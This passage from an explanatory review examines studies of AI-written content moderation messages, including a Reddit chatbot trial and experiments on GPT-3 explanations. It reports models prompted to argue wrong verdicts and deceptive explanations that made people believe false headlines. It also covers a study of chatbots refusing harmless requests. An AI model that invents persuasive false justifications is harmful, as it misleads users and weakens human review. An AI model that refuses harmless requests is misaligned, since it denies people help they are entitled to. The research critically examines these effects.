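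In the first wave, all three prompts also described the model's users as people who had posted toxic content, and included an instruction to help them see why the comment was inappropriate. A user whose comment had been removed by mistake was therefore talking to a bot whose instructions were written for people at fault. Suppose that Dana's forum had wrongly removed her post for quoting the word "vermin". A bot with these instructions would probably have kept explaining why the word is hurtful. She could have objected, but with almost no chance of changing anything, because the bot could not restore comments.

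Several people disliked being told how to behave by a machine. One accused the bot of trying to control people's thoughts by controlling their speech, and another called it "gaslighting" to make him responsible for the state of the site. Foote and colleagues think that users may respond worse to stories and reminders of norms when they come from a bot than from a person. That is plausible, because a bot has no experiences of its own to tell stories about and isn't a member of the community whose norms it is quoting. But no human moderator held the same conversations for comparison, and people sometimes dislike being lectured by humans too.

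Not all participants were negative about AI. One complained that Reddit's volunteers moderate to suit their own agendas, and said the only workable system was AI moderation with a human reviewing appeals.

### The following month

Foote and colleagues compared each person's comments in the four weeks before and after the removal. They measured the average toxicity of the comments, the share that Perspective scored at 0.5 or above, and how much people posted. They also recorded whether moderators removed anything else in the same community and, in the second wave, whether Reddit suspended the account.

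No chatbot made a statistically significant difference to any of these. The table shows the estimated effect of being assigned to any chatbot rather than to the control group, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Average toxicity (standard deviations) | −0.09 (−0.32 to 0.15) | 0.05 (−0.13 to 0.22) |
| Share of toxic comments (standard deviations) | −0.04 (−0.28 to 0.19) | 0.03 (−0.15 to 0.20) |
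| Any further removal (percentage points) | −2.4 (−13.2 to 8.4) | 0.2 (−8.0 to 8.5) |
| Suspension (percentage points) | not measured | −0.8 (−6.3 to 4.6) |
| Comments across Reddit (standard deviations) | 0.04 (−0.20 to 0.27) | 0.05 (−0.10 to 0.19) |
| Comments in the community (standard deviations) | 0.08 (−0.15 to 0.32) | −0.05 (−0.22 to 0.12) |

(The paper gives toxicity and activity in units of two standard deviations, so those figures are doubled here.)

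The estimates are close to zero, and the second wave, which had better conversations, looks no better than the first. But the intervals are wide. Roughly 70% of the control group in the first wave and 60% in the second had another comment removed within the month. The second wave's interval includes a fall of 8 percentage points, which would prevent more than one in eight of these cases.

We can work out how large an effect would have had to be for the experiment to find it. With the usual threshold for significance, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect about 2.8 times its standard error. For further removals, the standard errors were 5.5 points in the first wave and 4.2 in the second:

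2.8 × 5.5 ≈ 15 points, and 2.8 × 4.2 ≈ 12 points.

So the second wave was reasonably sure to detect an effect only if the chatbot reduced the risk of another removal from 60% to 48% or lower. That is a large effect to expect from a conversation with three messages on each side. A platform might be happy with a cheap bot that reduced the risk to 54%, but this experiment would probably have missed that effect.

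The averages also include people who were assigned to a chatbot but never replied. In the second wave, only about a quarter of those assigned had a reflective conversation. If the conversation had cut these people's risk of another removal by 20 percentage points and had no effect on anyone else, the average risk among everyone assigned would have fallen by only about 5 points.

The evidence therefore rules out a dramatic improvement but doesn't show that the conversations had no effect.

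### Why a good conversation might change nothing

People often say they will behave better and then don't. Psychologists call this the intention–behaviour gap, and it is a reason to doubt the role-players' claims in Cho's study as well. Foote and colleagues offer several explanations for the gap they found.

The researchers think the most compelling explanation is that people who had good conversations rarely misbehaved in the first place, so they had little room to improve. As evidence, they report that users whose comments were more toxic before the study were more likely to be hostile to the bot. This link exists, but the paper overstates its size. In the text, moving from one standard deviation below average toxicity to one above raises the probability of a hostile conversation by 0.801. The appendix table gives a rise of only 0.321 for moving across the entire toxicity scale, so the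 figure in the text can't be right. The other numbers in the table imply an increase of about 7 or 8 percentage points. Earlier toxicity also did not significantly predict whether a user would be reflective.

The figures for further removals don't fit this explanation well either. If reflective users were mostly people who had made a single mistake, they should have had fewer comments removed afterwards. In the first wave, their risk of a further removal was 13 points higher than that of other users who talked to the bot (interval from 5 points lower to 30 points higher), and in the second it was about 2 points lower. These comparisons are imprecise, but they don't suggest that reflective users were unusually well behaved.

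Because participants knew they were in a study, they may also have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, or agreed politely to end the conversation quickly. The "reflective" label did not require remorse, so it could include users who understood their behaviour and were content with it, like the one who said he enjoyed venting from "the safety of a keyboard".

The authors also raise a simpler explanation, which I find more convincing. Many participants already knew they had been rude, and said they had lost their temper or that the other person deserved it. Explaining a decision can help people who don't know what they did wrong, like many of the Reddit users surveyed in 2019. But a user who has told a stranger to fuck off usually knows the rule already, and needs to stop himself the next time he is angry, when the bot isn't there.

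The conversations could also have led some people to behave better and annoyed others into behaving worse, with the effects cancelling out. Foote and colleagues looked for this and found that neither hostile nor reflective conversations predicted a change in behaviour, though the intervals are again wide. Their measures would also miss some improvements, such as apologising or helping a newcomer.

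For future trials, the researchers suggest sending follow-up messages and asking users to make commitments, both of which address the problem of follow-through. They also suggest letting users reverse a ban by talking with the bot in good faith. This would give users a reason to take part but also a reason to fake remorse, so a trial would need to examine their behavior after they returned.

### Newer models and other field trials

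These results come from old models. Cho and colleagues used GPT-4 from 2023, and Foote's chatbots started on GPT-3.5 and moved to GPT-4 during the experiment. A current model might be less preachy and would have no trouble reading a whole thread. No newer published field trial seems to have tested a language model that talks privately with moderated users, so nobody knows whether these improvements would be enough to change what users do.

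The closest field evidence is about counterspeech, which means replying to a hateful post to challenge it, usually in public. *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* (Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel, 2024) reports an experiment with 2,664 people who had posted hateful content on Twitter/X. Some received a reply that Meta's Llama 3 wrote for their post, others received one of a few standard messages written by people, and a control group received no reply. The replies either appealed to empathy or warned of the consequences of such posts. Over the next two weeks, the standard warnings significantly reduced hate speech. The tailored replies did not reduce it and may have increased it.

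Being corrected by a machine was probably not the whole problem here. The replies came from accounts with ordinary English names that also posted about topics such as sunsets, so users had no direct sign that a language model was involved, though some may have guessed from the style. The standard and tailored messages also had different authors, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the tailoring or Llama's writing style was at fault. And a single public reply from a stranger is quite different from a private conversation that the user has agreed to. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a message written for one person will work better than a template.

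An earlier experiment in Poland had a more positive result, but it measured a different outcome. Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023), in *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, posted 753 model-written replies under tweets attacking Ukrainian refugees. Engagement with tweets that had at least ten views fell by more than 20%. This is useful because fewer people joined in, but it doesn't show whether the people who posted the tweets behaved better later.

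Giving the bot more context might address the complaint that it doesn't understand the situation. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 ways of generating replies, some of which gave the model earlier messages from the thread or the user's past comments. Crowdworkers found replies more persuasive when a simple prompt combined the conversation with the user's history. Several other ways of adding context made the replies worse. The study used Llama 2, an even older model, and its raters were onlookers, so it doesn't show how the people who wrote the toxic comments would respond.

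## Can a convincing explanation make a wrong judgement look right?

A language model that explains someone else's decision has to produce reasons for it even when the decision is wrong. If the reasons are convincing, readers may accept the mistake.

In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's explanations mislead people. They had GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, explain both why a tweet was hateful and why it was not, so one of the two explanations always defended the wrong verdict.

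The tweets came from HateXplain, a public collection in which three people had labelled each post. The researchers drew 25 tweets at random from each of four groups: those called normal by all three annotators, by two, or by only one, and those called hateful by all three. By majority vote, 50 of the 100 tweets were hateful. The annotators had disagreed on the 50 tweets in the middle two groups.

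GPT-3 received each tweet with three kinds of prompt:

- The plain prompt asked why the tweet was hateful, or why it was non-hateful.
- The step-by-step prompt asked the same question but started the answer with "Let's think step-by-step", which gets a model to write out its reasoning.
- The context prompt asked only for the background to the tweet and did not mention a verdict.

The researchers recruited 2,400 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk and Clickworker, a similar marketplace. Each of the 100 tweets had eight versions: one without an explanation, four with a single argument, two with both arguments side by side, and one with the background. Three people judged each version (100 × 8 × 3 = 2,400). They rated how hateful the tweet was from 1 to 5, and those who saw an explanation also rated its fluency, informativeness, persuasiveness and soundness.

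These were paid raters who had no stake in the tweets. GPT-3 only explained, and it argued for whichever verdict the researchers gave it.

### One tweet, argued both ways

One tweet, labelled non-hateful in HateXplain, began "maybe ban the nazis before u wanna worry about me tweeting". The table shows how raters responded to each version.

| Explanation shown | Persuasive (average) | Sound (average) | Hatefulness (three raters) |
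|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2, 2, 4 |
| Plain, "hateful" | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4, 1, 4 |
| Plain, "non-hateful" | 4.0 | 3.3 | 2, 1, 1 |
| Step-by-step, "hateful" | 3.0 | 2.7 | 3, 4, 1 |
| Step-by-step, "non-hateful" | 3.7 | 4.0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Context | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3, 4, 3 |

In its plain argument that the tweet was hateful, GPT-3 wrote that it "downplays the severity of Nazi ideology", even though the tweet's author wanted Nazis banned. The three raters didn't find this persuasive, but two of them still gave the tweet a 4. When GPT-3 instead pointed out that the author was only suggesting a ban on Nazis, nobody rated the tweet above 2.

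GPT-3's step-by-step argument that the tweet was hateful contradicts itself. The model first stated that the writer clearly believed Nazis should be banned, then concluded that the tweet downplayed how serious Nazis are. The average hatefulness rating with this explanation was the same as with no explanation.

The context version is perhaps the most worrying. GPT-3 wrote that the tweet referred to a recent controversy over Twitter's decision to ban certain users. This was a guess, since GPT-3 was given only the tweet, but raters gave it 4.0 for informativeness. They also rated the tweet as more hateful on average in this version than in any other. An explanation for a removal could also seem well informed when its background is invented.

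However, the six rows come from 18 different people, and nobody rated the tweet both before and after an explanation. The person who gave a 1 after reading the first "hateful" argument might have given a 1 anyway. To see whether explanations change judgements, we need the averages across all the tweets.

### When the false explanation scored higher

The next table has the average quality scores. The first number in each cell is for non-hateful tweets and the second is for hateful ones.

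| Explanation | Fluent | Informative | Persuasive | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, "hateful" | 3.91 / 3.85 | 3.65 / 3.75 | 3.37 / 3.60 | 3.49 / 3.70 |
| Plain, "non-hateful" | 3.33 / 3.04 | 3.21 / 2.59 | 3.03 / 2.33 | 3.14 / 2.35 |
| Plain, both | 3.92 / 3.90 | 3.39 / 3.38 | 3.20 / 3.19 | 3.20 / 3.35 |
| Step-by-step, "hateful" | 3.63 / 3.65 | 3.55 / 3.51 | 3.27 / 3.38 | 3.47 / 3.65 |
| Step-by-step, "non-hateful" | 3.65 / 3.42 | 3.65 / 3.39 | 3.21 / 2.79 | 3.41 / 2.88 |
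| Step-by-step, both | 3.60 / 3.49 | 3.51 / 3.35 | 3.21 / 3.02 | 3.41 / 3.26 |
| Context | 3.07 / 2.39 | 2.93 / 1.95 | 2.71 / 1.86 | 3.09 / 2.16 |

With the plain prompt, the false explanation that a non-hateful tweet was hateful scored 3.37 for persuasiveness, while the true explanation scored 3.03. The false explanation also scored better on the other three measures. For hateful tweets, the true explanation scored 3.60 for persuasiveness and the false one 2.33. GPT-3 therefore argued more persuasively that a tweet was hateful than that it was not, whichever was true.

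Wang and colleagues think this is because many of the non-hateful tweets contain slurs or swearing that are acceptable only in context. Pointing to an offensive word is easier than explaining why the context makes it acceptable. Dana's post has the same problem, since "vermin" is in the text but the reason she may use it is in an exception to Rule 2.

Asking GPT-3 to reason step by step nearly closed the gap for non-hateful tweets, to 3.27 against 3.21. Wang and colleagues report no significance tests for the quality scores, so small differences like this one may be due to chance. Most of the persuasiveness scores were only a little above the middle of the scale, although the researchers describe the explanations as high quality.

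### How far the ratings moved

How the explanations affected people's judgement of the tweets matters more than whether people liked the explanations. These are the average hatefulness ratings, with an asterisk where Wang and colleagues found a statistically significant difference from showing no explanation.

| Explanation shown | Non-hateful tweets | Hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
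| Plain, "hateful" | 3.64* | 3.94 |
| Plain, "non-hateful" | 2.73* | 3.57* |
| Plain, both | 3.14 | 3.97 |
| Step-by-step, "hateful" | 3.25 | 4.39* |
| Step-by-step, "non-hateful" | 2.69* | 3.81 |
| Step-by-step, both | 3.13 | 4.11 |
| Context | 2.82* | 4.05 |

The plain false explanation, written by GPT-3, raised the hatefulness rating of non-hateful tweets by 0.48 points. This was more than half of the 0.80-point gap between hateful and non-hateful tweets rated without explanations. The plain false defence of hateful tweets lowered their rating by 0.39 points.

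True explanations also shifted people's judgements, and on non-hateful tweets the shift was about as large (0.43 points). A persuasive explanation can therefore help a reader whose first impression was wrong, but the plain explanations also persuaded people when the verdict was wrong.

The step-by-step explanations did better, as the true ones had significant effects on both kinds of tweet and the false ones had no significant effect on either. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 had to invent convoluted arguments to defend a hateful tweet, and that readers found these unsound. This fits the soundness scores for hateful tweets, where the false step-by-step explanation got 2.88 and the true one 3.65. It doesn't fit the scores for non-hateful tweets, where readers rated the false explanation slightly sounder than the true one but were hardly influenced by it.

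Asking people how persuasive an explanation is may not be a good way to tell whether it persuades them. A platform that tests its removal messages with ratings could easily choose the wrong one.

### What the 20% figure means

Wang and colleagues also report that GPT-3's explanations can cause people to misclassify roughly 20% of tweets. This figure is weaker evidence than the study's averages, although it is the most quotable.

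The researchers counted a rating of 1 or 2 as non-hateful and a rating of 4 or 5 as hateful, then took the majority view of the three raters. They called a tweet misclassified if the raters who saw an explanation reached a different majority from the raters who saw none. They did not check either majority against HateXplain's label, so a tweet could count as misclassified even if the explanation had corrected an error. This would happen if three raters without an explanation wrongly called a tweet hateful and three raters who read a true one called it non-hateful.

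A convincing explanation could often make a wrong judgement look right. Raters who saw no explanation gave the non-hateful tweets an average score of 3.16, slightly on the hateful side of the scale.

The other problem is that two groups of three people will sometimes disagree whatever they have read. A rough calculation shows how often. If each rater has a probability *p* of calling a tweet hateful, the probability that a majority of three does so is

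*q* = *p*²(3 − 2*p*),

and the probability that two separate groups reach different majorities is 2*q*(1 − *q*).

If *p* is one third or two thirds for the 50 tweets that split HateXplain's annotators, two groups would disagree on about 38% of them. If *p* is 0.1 or 0.9 for the other 50, the groups would disagree on about 5%. The average is about 22%, so around 22 of the 100 tweets would change label even if nobody saw an explanation.

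The calculation ignores ratings of 3 and assumes that the paid raters were divided the same way as the original annotators, so the true figure could be higher or lower. But the result is close enough to 20% that the misclassification figure can't show much without a second group that also saw no explanation, which the study did not have.

This problem affects the averages less because each is based on about 150 ratings. They are good evidence that a plain false explanation can shift opinion, but not that it reverses the verdict on a fifth of posts.

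### Showing both sides

Wang and colleagues recommend showing the arguments for "hateful" and "non-hateful" side by side. They expected a balanced explanation to help people judge better. With both plain arguments, the average ratings were within 0.02 points of those given without any explanation, which suggests that a balanced explanation stops people from being misled.

Showing the two arguments together didn't help. Non-hateful tweets still averaged 3.14, whereas the true explanation alone had lowered the average to 2.73. Two-sided explanations seem to cancel out both the harm of a bad argument and the benefit of a good one.

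The plain version did worse on misclassification counts than on averages. Wang and colleagues found that a significant number of tweets still changed label when people saw both plain arguments, and that the step-by-step pair did better. Since the plain pair hardly changed the averages, many of those tweets may have changed label because different people rated them. The arguments could also have raised some tweets' ratings and lowered others by similar amounts.

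The step-by-step pair averaged 173 words, compared with 75 for the plain pair. Some of these longer explanations ran past the first screen on a phone, and 69 of the 300 people who received them did not scroll to the end. The argument for "hateful" came first, so anyone who stopped early may have read only the case against the tweet. Fewer tweets changed label once the researchers excluded these 69 people. But excluding them also left some tweets with fewer than three ratings, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers then decided the majority.

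These raters were paid to read. Someone who has just lost a post may be less patient.

Still, a two-sided message could be short. Dana might receive this one:

> Your post contains the word "vermin", which Rule 2 normally forbids. However, the rule allows members to quote such language to report it, and you may have been doing that.

She would at least learn that the exception exists, which the courteous message left out. But she still wouldn't learn about the timber yard, because the real problem was Rule 4 and the arguments on both sides would address a different question.

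A user who reads good arguments both for and against removing her post may reasonably ask why the platform removed it. Two-sided explanations probably make more sense for a moderator who is still deciding than for the author of a post that has already been removed.

### A wrong answer with and without reasons

Wang's experiment can't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the verdict. An explanation that begins "This tweet is hateful because..." gives readers both, so they might be following the verdict alone.

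*Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) examined this question using factual claims instead of moderation decisions. In the study, 589 people in the United States judged news headlines and another 610 judged trivia, though the paper's totals vary slightly. Each person rated 20 statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), received feedback from an AI system, and could then change the rating. About half of the feedback was wrong.

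Some people, chosen at random, saw only a label, such as "This is TRUE", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3. One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". In the deceptive explanation, GPT-3 wrote that the organisation was launching a nationwide bus tour that would stop in Raleigh.

The researchers chose explanations that stayed close to the headline and weren't repetitive, then checked the facts and logic by hand. The experiment therefore tested deceptive explanations near their best, and a moderation system that sends whatever the model produces may send weaker ones.

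The published version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), has the headline group as its main study and the trivia results in its appendix. The headline averages below are sums of coefficients from the paper's regression.

| Headline and feedback | Label only | Label with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False headline, correctly called false | 1.68 | 1.61 |
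| False headline, wrongly called true | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True headline, correctly called true | 3.62 | 3.77 |
| True headline, wrongly called false | 2.61 | 2.36 |

Wrong labels misled people more than the reasons attached to them did. Compared with correct labels, wrong labels raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.01. Adding a reason to a wrong label raised belief in false headlines by another 0.25 points and lowered belief in true ones by the same amount. This was enough to make people rate false headlines as slightly more believable than true ones.

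Danry and colleagues give larger numbers for true headlines, a fall of 1.72 from the wrong label and a further 0.72 from the explanation, but these are interaction terms. They measure how the effect on true headlines differed from the effect on false ones, not how far belief in true headlines fell.

The trivia results are a reason for caution. Wrong labels had an even larger effect there, but adding explanations made no statistically significant difference. Perhaps people who had no idea of the answer accepted the label, and an explanation could not sway them much further. The materials may also have contained errors. The 2024 paper lists "The black box in a plane is black" as a true statement and treats the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange.

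In moderation, a label roughly corresponds to a template message, and an explanation to a tailored one. Users who get a template are already told that the post broke a rule, and many people may believe it for that reason alone. This evidence suggests that a wrong tailored explanation would make users more likely to believe a wrong judgement, but that going back to templates would not solve the problem.

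### Are deceptive explanations more convincing than honest ones?

The title of the 2024 paper makes a stronger claim, that deceptive AI systems with explanations are more convincing than honest ones. The evidence is that people changed their ratings more after a deceptive explanation than after an honest one, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. The researchers say this comparison was not part of their preregistered analysis.

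The measure also favours deceptive explanations, because Danry and colleagues counted how far a rating moved in either direction. Suppose someone rates a true headline 4 out of 5. An honest explanation supports her rating and can raise it by at most 1 point, while a deceptive one contradicts it and could lower it by as much as 3. If she reasonably leaves her rating at 4 after reading the honest explanation, she counts as unpersuaded, even if she found it completely convincing.

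A fair comparison would need participants whose initial beliefs were equally far from what each explanation told them. Without that, the experiment supports the narrower claim that reasons can make a wrong label more convincing. The MIT Media Lab's project page, *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation*, also lists a paper whose title describes deceptive AI systems as "just as convincing as honest" ones, rather than more convincing.

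### Who saw through the bad arguments?

Some of the deceptive explanations were logically invalid, meaning the label wouldn't follow even if everything in the explanation were true. People believed a false headline less when GPT-3's argument for it was invalid than when it was valid (a coefficient of −0.35). When the argument was against a true headline, its validity made no significant difference.

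Danry and colleagues conclude that teaching people to spot invalid arguments could protect them. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited because they did not train anybody and the effect appeared for only one kind of headline. They also say the analysis is limited to people who saw explanations, but its table covers all 11,780 headline ratings, including those from people who saw only a label. It is therefore unclear exactly what they compared the invalid explanations with.

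Checking the logic would not have helped Dana much either. The courteous message says that Rule 2 forbids comparing people to animals and that her post does so. If both premises were true, the removal would follow. To see the error, she would have to know that Rule 2 exempts quotations, and someone who learns the rule only from the message won't know that.

Danry's team looked at three personal characteristics that might have protected people:

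- **Reflection:** People who did better on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were not significantly less affected by wrong feedback on headlines. The published version calls this analysis exploratory.
- **Trust in AI:** People who trusted the AI more were more influenced by wrong labels. Adding an explanation did not make this difference significantly larger.
- **Knowledge:** People who said they knew more about the topic believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation.

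The last result may not mean that knowledge makes people gullible. The study measured knowledge only by asking participants to report their own, after they had rated the headline. Someone who had just accepted a detailed explanation might have felt better informed because of it.

### From headlines to removed posts

Neither team studied people whose posts had been removed, and this matters because an author knows things that a rater doesn't. Dana knows that she was quoting a stranger, so a message accusing her of calling someone vermin is unlikely to convince her. In Foote's study on Reddit, one user told the bot that it had misunderstood whom he was insulting. Authors also have a motive to reject the verdict, whereas most raters probably don't care whether a stranger's tweet is hateful.

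Authors are much easier to mislead about the rules than about their own posts. Like many of the Reddit users surveyed in 2019, they may not know why their post was removed, and may never have read the full policy. If a model confidently tells them that quoting a slur is always forbidden, they may believe it. So a false explanation is probably most dangerous when it describes the post correctly but the rule incorrectly. Neither experiment tested this, because Wang's raters were given a definition of hate speech and Danry's participants were judging facts.

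The results apply more directly to people who review other users' posts. A volunteer moderator who sees a flagged post with the model's reason for flagging it is in much the same position as Wang's raters. Wang and colleagues worried that an explanation might convince a moderator that a harmless post is hateful. If it does, human review will catch fewer of the model's mistakes, even though the platform can truthfully say that a person checked the decision.

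Experienced moderators might resist convincing but wrong explanations better than paid raters, because they know the rules and have seen many similar cases, but they also have less time for each post. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023) used a task somewhat closer to moderation in *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, although their 283 participants were also online workers standing in for moderators. Each person checked 12 tweets that a classifier had flagged as anti-Asian hate, six of them wrongly.

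Each participant saw the tweet with its most influential words highlighted, with a small edit that would have changed the classifier's decision, or with no explanation. People who saw highlights were more accurate than people who saw edits, but neither group was significantly more accurate than people who saw no explanation. The reported averages are 47.6% for highlights and 46.5% for edits, about what guessing would achieve. These averages are too close together to match the effect size that Nguyen and colleagues report, so at least one of the reported figures must be wrong.

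Highlights did reduce the discomfort people felt when reading the tweets. An explanation can evidently make moderation less unpleasant without making it more accurate, so moderators who say they like an explanation tool may not be catching more errors with it.

The researchers had hoped to use ChatGPT to write the edits, but it changed the tweets too much, so they wrote the edits themselves. The study therefore shows how people use explanations when the system is wrong, but not how they respond to reasons written by a language model.

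Both of the main experiments used GPT-3, which is now very old. Danry and colleagues expect newer models to make fewer factual errors but also to be capable of deceiving more persuasively. A current model would probably not claim that a call to ban Nazis downplays Nazism, but if it had to defend the wrong verdict, it might find a much better argument. How many people are misled depends on how often the model is wrong and how convincing it is when it is wrong, and one could fall while the other rises.

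Newer experiments could also measure how people act on a wrong explanation. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a laboratory study in which researchers planted plausible errors in a language model's answers. Participants had a search engine beside the chat, and the researchers measured how much of the false information ended up in their finished work. A moderation version could give users a wrong reason for removing a post and then let them rewrite it. If the rewritten post still breaks the rule, the explanation has misled them, however they rate it.

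## Do better-presented reasons raise perceived fairness whether or not the decision is correct?

GPT-3's false explanations made harmless tweets look more hateful to readers, but those readers did not rate the fairness of a removal. It would be good if tailored explanations made correct removals seem fairer, but if they made wrong removals seem fairer by just as much, users would lose a reason to object when they should.

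An experiment could test this by crossing two things: whether the removal was correct, and whether the explanation was a template or tailored.

### The experiment that would answer the question

Researchers would collect posts that a forum had removed, some correctly and some by mistake. A language model would write a tailored explanation for each removal, given the post, the rule the moderator cited, and the same instructions to explain the removal to the author. If the researchers wrote the explanations themselves, they might put less effort into defending the mistakes. Each participant would see one removal with either a template or a tailored explanation, chosen at random, and rate the removal's fairness from 1 to 7.

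These are invented averages for two ways the experiment could turn out:

| | Template | Tailored, if accuracy makes no difference | Tailored, if it helps people tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct removal | 4.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Wrong removal | 2.8 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Gap | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

In the middle column, tailoring adds 1.2 points regardless of accuracy, and a wrong removal with a tailored message seems exactly as fair as a correct one with a template. In the last column, wrong removals gain only 0.2, so the explanation helps people tell the two apart. What matters is the difference between the two gains, which statisticians call an interaction:

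(5.2 − 4.0) − (4.0 − 2.8) = 0, or

(5.2 − 4.0) − (3.0 − 2.8) = 1.0.

A platform's ordinary user surveys probably wouldn't show whether better explanations make wrong removals seem fairer too. Suppose one removal in ten is wrong. The average rating would rise from 3.88 with templates to 5.08 if accuracy made no difference, and to 4.98 if the explanations helped people tell right removals from wrong ones. Both increases are more than a point, so an experiment to distinguish the two cases has to include far more wrong removals than users normally encounter.

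Detecting the interaction also takes a fair number of people. Ratings in the experiment by Gonçalves and colleagues had a standard deviation of roughly 1.7, so with *n* people in each of the four groups, the standard error of the interaction would be 2 × 1.7 ÷ √*n*. For an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 1.0, researchers would need about 91 people per group, or some 360 in total. For an interaction of 0.5, they would need about 1,450 in total.

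Tailored messages could raise perceived fairness equally for correct and incorrect removals without fooling anyone. Someone whose post is removed by mistake is treated better if she gets a polite, specific message than if she gets a template, and procedural justice theory predicts that she will notice. The researchers should therefore ask participants separately whether the decision was right, whether the forum treated the post's author fairly, and whether they would appeal in the author's place. It would be fine if tailoring improved only the rating of the treatment, but a problem if it led fewer people to want to appeal wrong removals.

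Better-presented reasons could also lower fairness ratings for wrong removals. If a message says plainly that Dana's post was removed because it contains the word "vermin", a reader who knows that Rule 2 allows quotation can see the mistake. A rating below 2.8 might then mean that the explanation had helped readers recognize the error.

Tailored messages tend to be longer and friendlier than templates. Testing a third message that is just as long and friendly but gives no specific reason would show how much of any gain comes from length and friendliness.

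### Which removals are wrong?

A panel of moderators can judge which removals were correct, as in Dana's case, but the panelists disagree when a rule is vague or a post is borderline.

Researchers could keep only the posts on which nearly everyone on the panel agrees. This would clearly separate correct decisions from wrong ones, but it would exclude the disputed cases, in which users most need an explanation. Researchers could instead record what share of the panel would remove each post, and test whether fairness ratings follow that share more closely when the explanation is tailored. The decision on a post that splits the panel evenly would then count as neither correct nor wrong.

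A moderator can also apply a bad rule correctly, so someone who thinks forums should allow all insults may fully understand a correct removal and still call it unfair.

That is one reason to control for agreement with the outcome, which affected fairness ratings more than explanations did in earlier research. The researchers could ask people whether they want the post to stay up, but they would have to ask before showing the explanation, because a persuasive explanation can change the answer. Adjusting for the changed answer would hide part of the effect they want to measure.

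A better control is to make the same removal correct for some participants and wrong for others. For example, everyone could read Dana's post without the sentence about the timber yard. Half would also read the real Rule 2, which exempts quotations, and the other half would read a version that bans the word "vermin" in every context. The post and the message accusing her of using the word would be identical, so both groups should sympathise with Dana equally. Some participants may dislike a rule with no exceptions, so the study should also include pairs of posts in which the rule stays the same and a detail changes, such as Dana's post with and without the timber yard.

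Participants must also see the post and the rule. If they see only the message, a false reason and a true one with the same wording will get the same rating, so the design guarantees a finding that accuracy makes no difference.

Users like Dana, whose posts are removed, are harder to study than onlookers because no forum should remove harmless posts on purpose for research. But forums already remove some by mistake. A platform could randomly assign either a template or a tailored message to each real removal, have a panel review a sample soon afterwards, and restore the posts that should have stayed up.

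No published moderation study appears to have used this full design. The closest evidence comes from studies of chatbots, government offices, banks, film recommendations and a system that redacts private information.

### A refusal with and without a reason

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied what people think when a chatbot declines a request. Their 480 American participants each put two prewritten questions to each of four chatbots, for a total of 3,840 question-and-reply pairs. Participants read a motive for every question and imagined it was their own. For "How do vaccines work?", they might be a medical student with an assignment, or someone writing a speech that falsely claims vaccines are harmful.

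GPT-4o had written all the replies beforehand. Some were full answers, and some were bare refusals, such as "I can't answer that". Others were refusals that included a reason or offered something related. Replies in the style the researchers call partial compliance were vague and general, with no indication that anything had been left out.

For half of the participants, the chatbots answered the harmless requests and refused the malicious ones, and for the other half they did the reverse. Refusing the speechwriter is roughly like a correct removal, and refusing the student is roughly like a wrong one, so the experiment varies both the style of a refusal and whether it was justified. Participants rated how ethically appropriate the reply was from 1 to 7, which is the closest the survey came to a question about fairness. The averages below are calculated from the paper's regression tables.

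| Reply | Harmless motive | Malicious motive | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 3.07 | 4.15 | 1.08 |
| Refusal with a reason | 4.20 | 4.84 | 0.64 |
| Refusal with an alternative | 4.10 | 4.40 | 0.30 |
| Partial compliance | 5.46 | 5.25 | −0.21 |
| Full answer | 6.12 | 5.81 | −0.31 |

Adding a reason to a bare refusal raised the fairness rating by 1.13 points when the refusal was unjustified and by 0.69 when it was justified, so the gap between justified and unjustified refusals shrank from 1.08 to 0.64. The two gains were almost equal for transparency (1.50 and 1.55) and satisfaction (0.78 and 0.74). These results look much more like the column of the invented example in which accuracy makes no difference than the one in which explanations help people tell whether a decision is correct. But Zheng and colleagues did not test these contrasts, and each refusal average comes from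 roughly 240 ratings, so the shrinking gap could be due to chance.

The paper's main claim is that the style of the reply largely shapes people's reactions, while their motive has negligible impact. However, a malicious motive made refusals seem more appropriate overall and full answers less so, and these two effects nearly cancel in the average over all replies. People did notice when a bare refusal was unjustified. Style also includes how much of an answer the reply contains, so the high scores for partial compliance may have little to do with presentation. Bare refusals and refusals with a reason are the fairest pair to compare, because neither answers the question.

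Zheng and colleagues also conclude that people with malicious motives react worse to being turned down than people with harmless ones. But their regression estimates 11 coefficients from only 10 combinations of motive and reply, so the interaction terms behind this claim have no unique values. In the averages, which don't have this problem, participants with malicious motives were 0.66 points more satisfied with bare refusals than those with harmless motives.

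The study's biggest weakness for our purposes is how it defines a justified refusal. The chatbot's reply depended on the question, not the motive, and an explanation of how vaccines work is harmless whoever asks for it. Participants rated full answers to malicious requests 5.81 for ethical appropriateness, higher than any kind of refusal, which suggests that many were pleased to get what their character wanted. They were also role-playing, and the researchers could not check how seriously they took it. Someone whose request a chatbot declines can rephrase it or look elsewhere, whereas Dana has lost something she wrote, and other members may have seen it disappear.

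### Reasons with nothing in them

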